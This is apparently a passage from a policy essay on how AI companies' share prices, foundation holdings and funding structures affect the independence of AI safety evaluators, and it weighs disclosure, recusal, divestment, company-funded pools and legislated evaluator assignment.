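TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. If the companies' shares fall, it says, funding for scrutiny will shrink just as the need for it grows. A foundation with half its assets in AI companies would lose 40 percent of its wealth if their shares fell by 80 percent, and might cut its grants proportionately.

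Whether the need for scrutiny also grows depends on why the shares fell. If investors decide that progress has stalled, companies may train fewer risky models and the field could manage with less funding. A fall after a serious accident or a burst of reckless competition is dangerous, because governments would want investigators immediately while some evaluators might be laying off staff.

A bad enough report could even cause Anthropic's share price to fall, which gives a foundation with a large holding a reason to dislike such a report. That reason is much weaker for an evaluator. An evaluator's salary might be a tiny part of what the foundation spends, so it would lose little if the foundation became somewhat poorer. It would lose far more if the foundation did not renew its grant. The claim that evaluators cannot risk hurting Anthropic's share price therefore exaggerates that danger and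 overlooks the more ordinary one that a researcher may not want to annoy the people who decide on renewal.

FTX's collapse shows the risk of relying on wealth that a donor has not yet given away. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. After the collapse, the people winding up FTX sold shares in Anthropic for $884 million, but the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. AI safety researchers who were counting on Bankman-Fried lost their grants even though the investment had done well. Transformer reports that organisations hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff have this example in mind, while many of those staff think the company is worth more than its current price. People who expect their shares to rise have a reason to delay giving, which keeps the field's future budget dependent on the company's share price for longer.

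### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and public money

A foundation could easily disclose its interests by naming the AI companies in which it or its donors hold shares, stating roughly what fraction of its assets is involved, and saying who can sell the shares and who attends board meetings. In Moskovitz and Tuna's case, naming the vehicle that holds the Anthropic shares would end much of the speculation. Disclosure would be adequate for most exploratory research. It helps less with assessments, because readers learn to trust a conflicted report less but still lack a better one. For example, a reader who learned of the lean in the table above would put the chance of danger at 38 percent instead of 17.

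Recusal works when the interest belongs to one person. A grantmaker whose spouse runs an AI company can stay out of decisions about its evaluators, and an evaluator can take someone off an assessment when the company being assessed offers them a job. A rule against joining a company within a year of assessing it would also reduce the temptation to go easy on it. Evaluators might have to pay staff during that year, because few people have the skills and companies can pay more. But recusal cannot deal with an interest that belongs to the whole foundation. If most of its future grants depend on Anthropic's shares, no one on the staff could safely take over the decision.

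Selling the shares would remove that interest, and Anthropic's listing should make this easier, but selling can be expensive for a charity. If Moskovitz and Tuna had sold the whole stake for $500 million, on the earlier estimates they might have given up between $3.5 billion and $11.5 billion that they can now spend on malaria, AI safety and their other causes. Few people who care about those causes would give up that much to remove a conflict of interest from grants to evaluators. A foundation could instead sell enough shares to endow its evaluation grants for ten years, invest the proceeds outside the AI industry, and let people with no stake make the grants. It could also sell shares donated by Anthropic's staff as soon as it received them. The foundation could still hope for more gifts after taking either step, so independent grantmakers matter as much as the sale.

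The alternative to philanthropic funding is for AI companies to pay for assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also argues that evaluators should charge for their work and be fairly compensated, as in more established industries. Payment by the company doesn't in itself corrupt an assessment, as long as someone else chooses the evaluator and the fee doesn't depend on the verdict. The Frontier Model Forum is therefore a poor choice to run the fund for long, because its members are the companies being assessed.

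A law could make evaluators more independent of AI companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have outside experts judge whether the companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. According to the commentary, this could create a market for verification and attract engineers and auditors to it. But a market could recreate the problem if each company could hire the most lenient auditor. A better design would adapt Reiss's proposal for drug safety studies, in which the government collects the fees and assigns the evaluators. It would also guarantee evaluators access regardless of what they had reported before. Companies could then no longer shut out evaluators who criticized them, a form of retaliation that neither divestment nor a richer foundation can prevent.

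Public funding also has problems. A government that wants its national companies to win may want lenient evaluations as much as any shareholder does. Berger also says that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. A levy set by law would at least let the institutes offer better salaries without asking for a new budget every year. Foundations would still be useful for checking the official evaluators, but they should pick grantees who have no shares in the companies and no plans to work for them.
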